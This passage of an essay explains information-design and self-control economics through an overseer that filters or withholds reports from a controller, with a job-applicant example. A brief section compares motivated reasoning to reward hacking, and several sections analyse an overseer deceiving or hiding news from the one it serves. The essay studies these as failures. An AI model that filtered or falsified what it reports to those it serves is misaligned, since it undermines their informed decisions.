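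In other cases, secrecy removes the reason to work. *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems with Incentives and Learning* (2026) describes an agent who values a result, but his effort improves it only to the extent that the principal discloses his work. With no disclosure, effort is a burden with no benefit, so he does nothing. With full disclosure, the benefit is proportional to η/σ² and the burden to κ/2, where η is how much he values the result, σ² is the noise in it and κ is how quickly effort becomes burdensome. He works if the benefit is larger. A scientist who cares about her published record might behave like this.

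A principal who can pay the agent more may not need to withhold bad news. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) describes a case in which an agent has a method known to work but doesn't know how hard the problem is. As time passes without a solution, both he and the principal become more pessimistic, and she keeps him working by raising his share of the reward. In the two-route example, promising the controller an extra 12 for success would lower its threshold to just below 18%. The overseer could then disclose the report and the controller would still try route B. If the promise applied only in the unfavourable world, it would cost 1,080 for every thousand controllers in the original example and produce 90 more successes than disclosure alone.

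### Commitment and conflict of interest

The rule that gives a 10% success rate requires the overseer to say "stop" five times in nine in the unfavourable world, although it would always rather say "try". If nothing holds the overseer to the rule once it has seen the report, a controller that expects it to say "try" every time will learn nothing from the word and will stop. The success rate then falls to zero, below the 6% the overseer would get by telling the truth.

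Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that commitment is a strong assumption but argue that many institutions come close to it. The law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, researchers must register drug trials before they gather data, and schools fix their grading policies in advance. *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* adds contracts and reputation as ways to commit. The investigator in that paper can also commit herself by deciding when to hand over a data set, because everyone will see what it shows. A friend who advises one applicant once has no contract and little chance to build a reputation, but he can commit by choosing a question to ask and letting her hear the answer.

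Senders need slightly less commitment than the basic model gives them. Kamenica (2019) describes an equivalent version in which the sender publicly chooses how much to find out, then privately learns the result and may withhold some of it, as long as anything he reveals is verifiable. Kamenica doubts that this equivalence matters much, because full commitment usually describes real institutions better. A sender without any commitment may do worse than in the basic model, but he can't do better. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences. So if the overseer could speak only before a single decision, no wording would lift it above 10%.

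Over longer periods, the principal may be able to choose what she tells the agent now without being able to commit to what she will say later. *Paying with information* (2023) analyses this case and finds that she almost always gathers information gradually.

Disclosing the report after the applicant has prepared requires much less commitment from her friend. By then he wants her to have it, because it will help her write a better letter whether the news is good or bad, so he has no reason to break his promise.

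The other condition is a conflict of interest between the overseer and the controller. If they value everything the same way, Good's theorem applies and full disclosure is best.

How much conflict is needed depends on the policy. With a single message at the start, the extra attempts all use route A in the unfavourable world, so the overseer gains only if it counts the effort of each at less than 10. With disclosure after preparation, the extra attempts use route B and bring 18 each, so the overseer gains if it counts the effort of each at less than 18. A friend who counted the applicant's effort at 17 out of 20 would tell her everything at the start if that were his only chance to speak, but if he could wait, he would let her begin first.

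## Why would a mind withhold information from itself?

The applicant's friend could gain by keeping quiet because he gave her effort less weight than she did. A similar conflict can arise when someone decides what she herself will know, even though she would both get the job and give up the evenings, because people's priorities change as the work gets closer. On Sunday the applicant may sincerely plan to spend Monday evening on the letter, but on Monday the evening may matter more to her than it did the day before.

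*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) models this as a conflict between a *planner*, a kind of overseer who cares about the person's whole life, and a *doer*, a kind of controller who acts and cares only about the present. Shefrin (2025) describes the paper as the first formal economic model of decisions made by two systems. The people it models may be able to work out their best plan and still fail to carry it out, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) puts it in its background to Thaler's Nobel Prize.

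In an earlier working paper, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) give each period of life its own doer, which controls that period's spending and ignores all the others. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and spend it. The planner can impose rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or make spending less enjoyable, for instance through guilt. They use the model to explain the popularity of Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest but helped people save.

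Neither method hides anything from the doer. Shefrin and Thaler do mention a technique that works by adding information. People who keep a record of what they eat tend to eat less. Hiding information wouldn't help with a doer this short-sighted anyway, because a letter takes effort now and brings any benefit only later, so the doer would never start it, however good the odds. Hiding bad news can help only if the doer gives the future some weight, but less than the planner does.

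### A case where ignorance pays

Suppose the effort of writing the letter on Monday is a loss of 20 to the applicant, and the job is a later gain of 100. On Sunday both are in the future, so she weighs them equally and wants to try if her chance of getting the job is above 20%. On Monday the effort is immediate and she counts the job at half its value, so she needs a 40% chance. Her true chance is equally likely to be 60% or 30%, and she would learn which from a message from the firm.

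| Chance of success | Value of trying, seen from Sunday | Value of trying, seen from Monday | What she does on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 10 | Tries |
| 30% | 10 | −5 | Stops |
| Unknown (45% on average) | 25 | 2.5 | Tries |

If she doesn't read the message, she tries and gets 25 on average, judged by the values she holds on Sunday. If she reads it, she gets 40 half the time and stops and gets nothing the other half, for an average of 20. On Sunday she therefore has a reason to leave the message unopened, even though it is true, free and relevant.

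Good's theorem doesn't apply because the applicant is present-biased. On Monday she draws the right conclusion from the message but doesn't do what is best by Sunday's values. Trying is best by those values at either chance of success, so an applicant who still held them on Monday would try either way and get 25 with or without the message. *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* separates not wanting to know something from not wanting to use it, and places lack of self-control in the second group. The applicant fits there because she minds how she would act on the information, not having it.

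The timing of her decision also matters. By her values on Monday, reading the message is worth 5 and trying without reading it is worth only 2.5, so she would open it then. To stay ignorant, she has to delete it on Sunday or give it to someone else.

Saying she is better off without the message favours her judgement on Sunday over her judgement on Monday, which needs some justification. Shefrin and Thaler give the example of a man who prefers fish for dinner at three in the afternoon and meat when dinner comes. Those facts don't determine which he should buy if he shops at three. Another man always orders too much when he is hungry and can smell the food in a restaurant, and he recognises this as a mistake. He has good reason to order by telephone in the afternoon. The applicant's case is like his only if she too regards her reluctance on Monday as a weakness. If her Sunday plan ignores how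 tiring the letter is, her judgement on Monday may be the better one.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, follow a person through a long series of choices. At each point she decides whether to consume something that may harm her later, and can learn for free how harmful it is. Because she can't commit to what she will consume or learn in future, she may stop learning before she knows the truth, which they call *strategic ignorance*. They show that every pattern of behaviour that includes strategic ignorance is better for all her successive selves than learning everything. Each self has a reason not to learn more, because later selves will also know whatever it learns.

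In that model, good news is dangerous because it can make the later self put in less effort. For example, a smoker who overestimates the harm of cigarettes might smoke more if she learned the truth. In general, the earlier self wants to avoid any news that would reduce the later self's effort, whether or not it is pleasant.

### Which news does the damage

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) analyzes when the benefits of ignorance outweigh its harms. Let *V* be the value of success to a person and *c* the effort required, measured in the same units. She multiplies the value of anything that comes later by *δ*, and multiplies the value of success by a further *β* when the effort is immediate. Her later self tries if the chance of success is above *c*/(*βδV*), but her earlier self wants her to try whenever it is above *c*/(*δV*). With *c* = 20, *V* = 100, *δ*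 = 1 and *β* = ½, these thresholds are 40% and 20%.

Suppose the later self would try if she didn't learn her exact chance. Learning that it is below 20% stops an attempt that both selves would regret, which is a gain for the earlier self, but learning that it is between 20% and 40% stops an attempt that the earlier self wanted, which is a loss. If every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the gain and the loss both average 2, so the applicant gets an average of 30 whether she learns her chance or not. If she counted the job at slightly less than half on Monday, she would do better not to know her chance, and if she counted it at slightly more, she would do better to find out.

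A friend who knows her chance could help her more by telling her only whether it is above 20%. If it is, her chance is 60% on average, which is enough to make her try on Monday. She then makes every attempt that is worthwhile by her values on Sunday, and no others, and gets 32. Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022) show in *Information Nudges and Self-Control* that a cutoff like this is always among the best ways to warn people with present bias about a harmful product. Full transparency is best for people without the bias.

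The right cutoff depends on the strength of the bias. If the applicant counted the job at only a quarter of its value on Monday, she would need an 80% chance, and being told "above 20%" would no longer persuade her. Her friend would have to raise the cutoff to 60% so that the chances above it averaged 80%. She would then miss every worthwhile attempt with a chance between 20% and 60%, but she would still get 24, compared with 14 if she knew her exact chance and 0 if she knew nothing. Mariotti and colleagues point out that finding the right cutoff requires knowing a person's bias precisely. For a population with two degrees of self-control, they find that the best warning has three colours, with red deterring everyone and yellow deterring only those with more self-control.

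How much the applicant could lose by reading the message also depends on her initial confidence. In the case where her chance is either 60% or 30%, suppose the probability that it is 60% is only one in four. Her average chance is then 37.5%, so she would stop without news, and reading the message raises her payoff from 0 to 10. If that probability is just over one in three, she would try without news, and reading lowers her payoff by almost 7. At nine in ten, reading lowers it by only 1. So a person loses the most from reading when she is barely confident enough to try, and gains the most when her confidence is just below that level.

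Bénabou and Tirole use the same reasoning to explain *self-handicapping*, in which people damage their own performance. In experiments, people with fragile confidence chose to take an impairing drug before an intelligence test. An applicant might similarly rush a letter in ten minutes so that she learns nothing about her ability from a rejection. This makes sense if the later effort her confidence will support is worth more than the chance of acceptance she gives up.

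### Confidence and memory

People may value confidence because it is pleasant or because it helps them convince others. Bénabou and Tirole focus on a third reason, that confidence motivates people. If success depends on ability multiplied by effort, a person who thinks she is able expects more from each hour of work and is less likely to give up. Someone who knows on Sunday that she will be tempted to quit on Monday can therefore benefit from protecting her opinion of herself.

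But bad news often arrives unasked, and the applicant may then try to forget it. Bénabou and Tirole assume only that her actions affect how likely she is to recall the news later, not that she can delete a memory at will. She might dwell on praise and avoid reminders of criticism, or look for reasons to discount the critic, as a researcher might after a hostile seminar.

She also knows that she does this. Suppose that bad news would put her chance at 30%, and that if there was none, her chance is 60%. Let *q* be the probability that there was no bad news and *λ* the probability that she remembers it if there was. If she can't recall any on Monday, the probability that there really was none is

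*r* = *q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *λ*)].

With *q* at one half, a woman who never forgets bad news knows that a blank memory means there was none, and she puts her chance at 60%. If she forgets half of the bad news, *r* is two-thirds and she puts her chance at 50%. If she forgets all of it, she learns nothing from a blank memory and puts her chance at 45%. That is still above the 40% she needs in order to try, so she tries every time and gets 25, compared with 20 if she remembered all of it. Forgetting helps her even though she knows how unreliable her memory is.

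### When forgetting makes things worse

Now suppose that bad news comes three times in four. If she always forgets it, her chance when she remembers no bad news is only 37.5% on average, and on Monday she stops. She stops even when there was no bad news and her chance is 60%, because she can't tell whether she has forgotten any.

| Her memory | Payoff if bad news comes half the time | Payoff if it comes three times in four |
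|---|---|---|
| Always keeps bad news | 20 | 10 |
| Always loses it, and she knows this | 25 | 0 |
| Always loses it, and she has no idea | 25 | 17.5 |

In the last column she would do better to be honest with herself, but she can't just decide to be. If she took a blank memory to mean there had been no bad news, she would gain by forgetting any bad news that arrived on Sunday, because by Sunday's values an attempt with a 30% chance is worth 10 and stopping is worth nothing. She knows she would give in to this temptation, so she doesn't trust her memory. She wouldn't trust her friend either if he were known to say "try" whatever he had heard.

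The bottom row shows that forgetting works best on someone who never notices it. Bénabou and Tirole think such complete unawareness is implausible, because a person who regularly forgets unwelcome facts will probably notice the pattern. They find that their main results still hold if she only partly corrects for her forgetting.

Honesty and denial can each sometimes sustain themselves. In an example based on theirs, bad news means a 10% chance of success, no bad news means 90%, and bad news comes three times in four. On Monday the letter costs 8 if the applicant is fresh and 40 if she is tired. If she is usually honest with herself, she takes a blank memory to mean a 90% chance and will write the letter even when tired. Forgetting bad news would then be dangerous, since she might spend 40 on a 10% chance, so she lets herself remember it. If she is usually in denial, she takes a blank memory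 to mean only a 30% chance and writes only when fresh. Forgetting is then safe, because at worst she spends 8 on an attempt worth 10.

If she is equally likely to be fresh or tired, honesty gives her 16.5 on average and denial 11. Yet someone already in denial has no reason to remember the next piece of bad news, because remembering it once won't restore her trust in her memory. If she were tired only 7 evenings in 100, denial would be slightly better, at 20.5 against 19.9. Which is better depends on how often self-doubt stops her from using good news. When Bénabou and Tirole assume that the burden of effort is equally likely to take any value within a wide range, self-deception is always worse than honesty.

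A person can guard against self-deception by making bad news harder to forget. Charles Darwin made it a rule to write down immediately any fact that went against his results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that friends and therapists can also help by remembering what a person would rather forget.

Their model also shows how most people can be overconfident even if everyone reasons correctly. Overconfidence is a common finding. In one survey they cite, 94% of college professors thought they were better than their average colleague. If bad news comes three times in four and everyone forgets it, three-quarters of people overestimate their chances by 7.5 percentage points and the rest underestimate theirs by 22.5. The errors average out to zero, as they must if people reason correctly.

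The same motive can make a person hide good news from herself. A student who only needs to pass an exam may work less if she thinks she is clever, so she has a reason to put her earlier grades down to luck. Bénabou and Tirole propose using such cases to test their theory. If confidence matters because it motivates, people should play up their ability where it makes effort more worthwhile and play it down where it replaces effort. If they simply enjoy thinking well of themselves, they should play it up in both cases.

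### A supervisor that knows less

An overseer can withhold only what it knows, and in Shefrin and Thaler's comparison of a person to a bank, the part in charge lacks information. The bank's owner used to interview loan applicants himself and also run their details through a scoring program. He then hires an employee who interviews just as well but doesn't keep the profits. The employee learns things about applicants that the owner never hears, and may use them carelessly or dishonestly. The owner may therefore drop the interviews and rely on the program, or let the employee overrule it only in borderline cases.

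Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, model the brain this way. The supervising system gives more weight to the future than the acting system does, but lacks information that the acting system has. It can't give good orders case by case, so it sets rules. When the two systems weigh the future differently, the best rule ties consumption to work. An earlier version (Brocas and Carrillo, 2006) states this rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today".

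An example with invented numbers shows why such a rule helps. Suppose an evening off is worth 30 to the applicant when she is exhausted and 12 on an ordinary day, but does 20 worth of harm later. The two kinds of day are equally common, and only the acting system can tell them apart. It counts the later harm as 10, so it would take every evening off, which by the supervisor's values is worth 1 a day on average. A ban would be worth 0. The supervisor does better by requiring a chore before any evening off, unpleasant enough to subtract 5 from its value. On an ordinary day, that leaves 7, which is less than the 10 of harm the acting system counts, so she works. When she is exhausted, it leaves 25, so she still takes the evening off. The average rises to 2.5, even if the chore has no other use, because the rule makes the acting system reveal which kind of day it is.

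The systems may instead differ because the acting system responds too strongly to some temptations. The best rule is then to cap consumption and let that system use its information to choose any amount below the cap. Brocas and Carrillo use such rules to explain why people track different kinds of spending separately.

These supervisors have the opposite problem from the friend, who knows what the manager wants and has to decide whether to say so. Most people are probably in both positions. On Sunday the applicant may know more about her chances than she will let herself remember, but she won't know how tired she is until Monday. Rules also have risks. In *Willpower and personal rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) argue that people who judge their willpower by their past behaviour may follow rules so rigidly that they become misers or workaholics.

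### What the brain has to do with it

Of the researchers who proposed these models, only Brocas and Carrillo say they start from neuroscience. They take from it the assumptions that brain systems have different time horizons and access to different information. Evidence for both would support the claim that there is conflict within the brain, but it wouldn't show that each system pursues its own aims rationally, or that one can make rules the other has to follow. Those ideas come from the economics of firms.

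Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences. Carrillo and Mariotti, and Bénabou and Tirole, model a conflict between the same person at different times, which doesn't require two systems. Their models depend on present bias, which has a good deal of support from experiments and everyday life, although representing it with a single extra discount, *β*, is a simplification. Bénabou and Tirole also cite psychological research in which people recalled their successes better than their failures. That supports selective memory, but it doesn't show that people forget in order to stay motivated.

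Some experiments suggest other motives. Balietti and colleagues offered people in India information about how much air pollution shortens lives in their district, and later asked them to recall it. People remembered it better if the researchers had first strengthened their belief that their own actions could make a difference. The same thing happened in the United States. The researchers attribute this partly to how distressing the information is to think about, and that distress would matter even to someone with perfect willpower.

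In the experiment described in *Strategic self-ignorance*, people about to eat a restaurant-style meal could find out for free how many calories it contained. 58% chose not to, and as a result those at risk ate significantly more. The paper's explanation is that not knowing spared them the guilt of overeating. In Shefrin and Thaler's model, guilt is one way the planner controls the doer, so these diners were using ignorance to help the doer avoid that control.

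## How does an overseer that filters information go wrong?

The diners who avoided the calorie count acted as their own overseers, and those at risk ate more as a result. An overseer that wants the controller to succeed can also do harm. In the two-route example, withholding the report raises the success rate from 30% to 35%, but only if the controller has no other routes, suspects nothing and makes a single attempt, and the overseer can be wrong about any of these conditions.

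### Hiding the better route

An overseer that hides the report to avoid discouraging the controller also hides the fact that route B is now better than route A, at 18% against 10%.

Withholding the report loses no successes if the controller would have stopped on hearing it, so the overseer needs to be fairly sure that it would. If the overseer doesn't know exactly how much the controller values success, it can't tell whether the controller would respond to the report by switching to route B or by stopping. Withholding produces more successes only if the chance of stopping is above 44%, the point at which withholding and disclosure both have a 10% success rate. The friend may think the applicant is easily discouraged, but if she needs the job more than he realises, withholding the information deprives her of the better letter.

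The overseer may also not know all the routes open to the agent. The applicant's former colleague could give her a 30% chance of success in the unfavourable world, but her friend has never heard of him. If there is more than a one in three chance that the bad news would make her think of the colleague, telling her leads to more successes than staying silent. The friend can see how the news affects the routes he knows about, but not which new ones it would make her look for, so he will tend to overestimate the damage.

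A false report has the same effect. If the friend tells her that the manager wants a salesperson, she takes route A with even more confidence and has even less reason to think of her colleague.

The overseer's best reply is to separate the useful part of the news from the discouraging part. It can wait until the controller has done the work that both routes need, or it can recommend route B without explaining why, although the recommendation also gives the controller some information.

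### Reading the filter

As explained earlier, a controller that thinks about the advice to take route B will infer that the world is unfavourable. Vaguer advice wouldn't help, because no belief about the world can bring route B's chance of success up to the 20% threshold. The chance is 18% if the controller is certain that the world is unfavourable, and lower if it thinks the world might be favourable. To get the controller to take route B, the overseer would have to lie about the route or rely on the controller to obey without thinking.

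An overseer can also reveal bad news by staying silent. Suppose the applicant's chance is equally likely to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. Her friend knows which it is and can prove it. She works harder the higher she thinks her chance is, and he wants her to work as hard as possible. If he never said anything, she would assume 30%, so he tells her when it is 40% or 50%. His silence then means 10%, 20% or 30%, which averages 20%, so he also tells her when it is 30%. That lowers the average to 15%, so he tells her when it is 20% too. He now stays silent only when her chance is 10%, and she works this out.

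Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves it for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The buyer purchases more if she expects higher quality, and the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Let *x* be the facts he has, *r*(*x*) his report and *θ* the quality. He could always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves her expecting less than the full facts would:

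*E*[*θ* | *x*] ≤ *E*[*θ* | *r*(*x*)].

We can now average each side over all the facts the salesman might have. If the buyer understands how he chooses his reports, both averages equal the quality she expected before he spoke. If the left side were ever smaller, its average would be smaller too, so the two sides must always be equal. Whatever the salesman leaves out, she ends up expecting the same quality as if she had seen all the facts. Milgrom describes her attitude as extreme skepticism, meaning that she assumes anything he conceals is unfavourable.

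### When silence still works

The argument requires, among other conditions, that the receiver can adjust her action by degrees, as a buyer can by purchasing a little more or less. The two-route example fails this condition because the controller either makes an attempt or doesn't. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that when the receiver has only two actions, a sender with good news may not mind being mistaken for one with worse news, as long as the receiver still does what he wants. In the original example, a controller without news takes route A, so an overseer with good news gains nothing by announcing it. Silence in both worlds can therefore last even if the controller knows exactly what the overseer is doing.

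Filtering can also break down easily. The friend might share good news simply because he enjoys sharing it. If he shares it no more than three times in four, his silence still leaves the applicant at least 20% confident that the manager wants a salesperson, which is enough for her to send the letter. If he shares it more often, his silence leaves her too doubtful to send the letter, so he has to withhold at least a quarter of the good news to protect her from the bad.

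If the world has only a 10% chance of being favourable, the applicant stops unless she hears something encouraging. The friend then has to pass on good news, so his silence means bad news. The rule described earlier would do better, but only if he could commit to it.

If there are many possible states, a sender may not need to commit in advance. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) describes a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the seller profits only if the buyer takes the product bundled with an add-on, which she does if she expects the quality to be at least 0.75. With full disclosure, he sells the bundle a quarter of the time. If he instead proves only that the quality is above 0.5, whenever it is, the buyer expects an average of 0.75 and he sells the bundle half the time. When the quality is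 below 0.5, he can't prove that it is higher, and revealing the exact quality wouldn't sell the bundle either.

Such a plan can fail when a third action is available. Suppose the seller earns 1 from the bundle and 0.6 from the product alone. Under the plan he would most like to commit to, he sells only the product in some cases where the quality is above 0.75. In those cases he would prefer to reveal the quality and sell the bundle, so he won't follow the plan unless something binds him to it. Similarly, a friend whose silence gets the applicant to write a quick letter will speak up if his news would get her to write a careful one.

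Silence is also harder to interpret if the overseer may have nothing to report. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's research into his product is sometimes inconclusive. He stays silent when he learns that the quality is low, and the buyer can't tell whether he found bad news or nothing conclusive. The applicant's friend can hide bad news from her in the same way. Even if he always passes on good news, she will keep going when he is silent as long as he hears nothing from the firm at least a quarter of the time.

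The friend may also have a reason not to speak, such as the risk of trouble for repeating what he hears at work. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both this risk and ignorance as a disclosure cost that only the sender knows. A sender who knows nothing is like one whose cost is infinite. In the example with five possible chances, suppose speaking is as bad for the friend as a drop of 6 points in the applicant's confidence. When her chance is 20%, he would rather let her assume 15% than speak and get the equivalent of 14%. The unravelling can stop there. If speaking is only as bad as a drop of 4 points, he gets the equivalent of 16% by speaking, and the outcome is the same as before.

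Costs therefore don't guarantee that silence will work. Bertomeu and colleagues show that unravelling can still happen despite them, especially if very bad outcomes are common enough to make silence look very bad. They also fit their model to companies' earnings forecasts, in which managers volunteer a substantial amount of bad news. Models with a fixed cost can't explain this.

The applicant may be able to take in only a few facts. If Milgrom's buyer can absorb only *k* of them, the salesman can report the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. By the same reasoning, an applicant whose friend gives her three encouraging facts can infer that any others he might know are no more encouraging than the weakest of the three.

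Unravelling can also fail if the sender has no way to prove exactly what he knows. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), which attributes this point to several earlier papers, finds conditions under which the sender still reveals everything if he had to acquire the information himself.

People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was withheld unless they received repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. An applicant might therefore not suspect a friend's silence the first time, but will probably learn what it means after relying on him for years.

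The overseer's best defence is to withhold both good and bad news. This works if the controller would try without any news. Lying does not solve the problem if the controller expects the overseer to lie.

### Serving the controller's confidence

An overseer that withholds news to help the controller succeed will often judge its work by whether the controller stays confident, because it can see confidence immediately, while success comes later or not at all. But a controller can have either one without the other.

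If the overseer passes on only good reports and the controller doesn't know this, the controller expects a 60% chance of success in the favourable world and 35% in the unfavourable one. Its average confidence is 47.5%, compared with 35% if it heard nothing. It still takes route A in both worlds, so its success rate stays at 35%.

Now suppose the controller has already done the preparation that both routes need, so that bad news would make it switch to route B instead of stopping. Disclosing the report would lower its confidence from 35% to 18% but raise its actual chance of success from 10% to 18%. An overseer that aims for success would disclose the report, but one that aims to keep the controller confident would hide it. In the unfavourable world, hiding it would mean 40 fewer successes for every 500 controllers.

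*Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives an everyday example of one part of a mind exploiting another in this way. Someone playing the computer game *Civilization* at 10 p.m. knows he should go to bed. His short-range planner tries out thoughts, true or not, until one satisfies the long-range planner, such as the thought that this turn isn't a natural stopping point.

A commenter on the essay compares this failure to *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. He suggests it can arise whenever one part of a system generates ideas and another evaluates them. His other example is a frightened child who covers her eyes, which removes the warning but not the danger. An overseer that hides bad news to keep the applicant cheerful similarly removes the applicant's warning without fixing the problem.

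According to another commenter, this can happen without a deceiver. If a mind plans by searching for thoughts that seem good, it will discover that it can avoid an unpleasant possibility by not thinking about it. He adds that anxiety partly corrects for this by forcing attention back to some problems that the search would otherwise leave out.

The essay's explanation doesn't cover every case. One reader asks why gamblers overestimate their next lottery ticket, since they seem to get no short-term reward from doing so unless the belief is itself rewarding. An overseer that treats confidence as a reward in itself has the same fault.

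Other readers see some benefit in motivated reasoning. If two options are almost equally good, a little unjustified confidence can help a person choose one and see it through. One reader who refuses to reason this way reports spending much more time undecided. But this argument applies only when the options are nearly equal, and in the unfavourable world one of the applicant's two letters is almost twice as likely to succeed as the other.

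The remedy is to judge the overseer by the controller's results and by the resources the controller uses to get them. This applies whether the overseer lies or stays silent, since either can keep someone content on the wrong route.

### Protecting a false belief

The previous failures can occur whether the overseer withholds information or lies, but a lie must also fit with everything else the controller knows. In *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a lie spreads through three levels. Someone who denies that humans evolved must also deny either many facts about the human body or the theory that connects them. To defend that denial, he must then misdescribe the rules of science, such as what "theory" means.

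Yudkowsky thinks the same happens with self-deception. He imagines someone who believes there is a dragon in his garage. When another person asks for evidence, the believer says that beliefs about dragons don't need any. The other person explains that all beliefs need evidence, just as a mapmaker has to walk the streets to draw an accurate map. The believer replies that there is still a chance, so he doesn't have to give up his belief. To protect that one belief, he has rejected a rule that he needs for all his others.

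The same could happen to a job applicant. Suppose her friend has told her that the manager wants a salesperson, but the advertisement asks for an engineering degree. He then has to explain the difference. He might say that firms copy their advertisements from old ones, but if she believes him, she will pay less attention to the next advertisement too. He might instead teach her that nobody can know her chances until she tries. That would keep her from giving up on this application, but it would also keep her from giving up on hopeless ones.

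Lies don't always spread like this. Yudkowsky's opening example was a pebble from a driveway, which he thought a geologist would recognise as not coming from a beach. A geologist commented that he couldn't tell, because most driveway pebbles do come from beaches. A small lie about something hard to check may never be contradicted by another fact. Another commenter objected that people who deceive others on purpose, such as marketers, can know exactly what they are doing. An overseer could likewise keep an accurate picture and give the controller a false one. But the controller does the planning, so the false picture would still damage the reasoning the system most needs to get right.

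When the overseer and the agent are parts of one person, the agent may not even believe the lie. A post on the discussion site LessWrong describes a woman who decided at school to act as if she believed in God, and later said that she had come to believe. When asked about her religion, she talked only about how the belief helped her, never about how God did. The writer concludes that she wrongly believed she had deceived herself into believing in God. Beliefs of this kind don't guide a person's expectations. A job applicant might keep saying she is sure to get the job while planning for rejection and putting little effort into her application letter.

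An overseer that withholds information has no false claims to defend, but it may have to withhold more and more to keep the agent from working out what is missing. To stop the applicant learning what the manager wants, her friend may also have to keep her away from the advertisement, the firm's website and the last person who held the job. If there are five such hints and he has an independent 90% chance of intercepting each, he has a 59% chance of intercepting them all. The hints he intercepts might also have helped her write the letter.

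Withholding is harder when the applicant asks him directly whether he has heard anything, because he must then tell her, lie or refuse to answer. Refusing will reveal that he has heard something unless he also refuses when he has heard nothing. An overseer that wants to withhold information without lying therefore needs to set a policy for such questions before anyone asks.

### Who checks the overseer?

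So far we have assumed that the overseer reads the report correctly and knows how the controller will respond. In practice it may get either wrong, or it may have the wrong goal. The controller can't correct these mistakes because it doesn't know what the overseer has withheld.

Adding a second overseer to check the first solves only part of the problem. The friend might ask his wife whether he should tell the applicant. If she knows only what he tells her, he can filter the facts for her just as he does for the applicant. If she has her own source at the firm, she can catch some of his mistakes, but then someone has to check her judgement too, and the same is true of any overseer above her.

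Because time is limited, the chain of overseers checking overseers stops before it reaches one whose judgment has been justified. Suppose the friend, who is the first overseer, misjudges one case in five, and the applicant loses 20 units from each mistake, or 4 on average. Each further overseer catches half of the remaining mistakes but takes 0.8 units of time and trouble. The second overseer saves her 2 units and the third saves 1, but a fourth would save only 0.5. It therefore makes sense to stop at three overseers, with a 5% error rate, even though nobody has checked the third overseer or the assumption that each one catches half the mistakes.

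All reasoning eventually relies on some unchecked method. A company can review its projects and then review its reviews, but at some point it will rely on a method it hasn't reviewed. Without an overseer, the controller's own judgement would be unchecked too. But an overseer's mistakes are harder to detect, because it never finds out what the controller would have done with a report it withheld. A controller that acts on what it knows will see some of its mistakes in the results.

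A more promising reply to the regress is that a method can be used to examine itself. A friend who is good at judging other people's decisions can apply the same standards to his own, and may notice that he always finds a reason to stay silent when speaking would be awkward. This can show him that he doesn't follow his standards, though it can't prove that they are sound.

An overseer that filters information is least reliable when deciding whether to filter at all. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* says, partly in jest, that the secret rationality of motivated reasoning is the ultimate conclusion to reach by motivated reasoning. It recommends discounting such arguments without dismissing them completely. An overseer that enjoys its influence, or dislikes giving bad news, should discount its own case for withholding information in the same way.

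The overseer can also test its prediction by sometimes disclosing the report. Out of 500 controllers in the unfavourable world, it could give the report to 50 chosen at random. If they all stop, the overseer loses about 5 successes and confirms its prediction. If they all switch to route B, about 9 succeed instead of 5, and the overseer learns that withholding the report has been reducing the number of successes. It can see immediately whether they stop or switch, before any results come in. A friend with one applicant can't run this experiment, but he can consider how she reacted to bad news in the past.

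### Missing the time to quit

An overseer goes wrong when it filters out bad news that should make a controller stop. For example, someone who keeps finding reasons to play one more turn of a game doesn't need help persevering, and a filter that removes every reason to stop will keep him playing all night.

Suppose the firm advertises the same job every month and always wants the same kind of candidate. Without any news, the applicant sends the letter about sales. If it fails, the probability she gives to the favourable world drops from 50% to 31%. Route A's chance of success is then about 25%, so she sends the letter again. After a second failure, that chance is about 18% and she stops. In the unfavourable world, she spends 38 on average for a 19% chance of a job worth 100, an expected loss of 19 that the report would have prevented.

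Here withholding information only delays her quitting, because she can learn from her own failures. A lie can prevent it. If her friend explains away every rejection, perhaps by saying that the letter must have got lost, she will keep thinking her chance is 35%. In the unfavourable world she will need ten letters on average to get the job, spending 200 on a job worth 100. But if the firm keeps advertising, she will eventually get it, so an overseer that counts only successes would see a perfect record.

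Quitting can also lead to more successes if the overseer counts success at whatever the agent does instead. Suppose the applicant could use the same evenings to apply to another firm, where she has a 30% chance of an equally good job. Without news, she prefers the letter about sales, which is worth 15 to her, to the other application, which is worth 10. If she learns that the world is unfavourable, she applies to the other firm. Out of a thousand applicants, 350 get a job at one of the firms if the overseer withholds the report and 450 do if the overseer discloses it, so withholding it to keep her trying for the first job lowers her chance of getting any job.

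Rather than hide everything, the overseer could promise to pass on any news that makes quitting right by the controller's own values, and withhold only news that would make the controller quit too soon. The controller could then correctly take silence to mean that the attempt is still worth making. This is the best version of filtering, and it resembles the cutoff described earlier for people with present bias. But it works only if the overseer judges correctly when quitting is right and has no other reason to keep the controller going.

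### If the overseer is reliable and shares the controller's interests

Five of these failures disappear if the overseer makes no mistakes and shares the controller's interests, and the controller uses information well. By Good's theorem, the overseer then has no reason to withhold free information.

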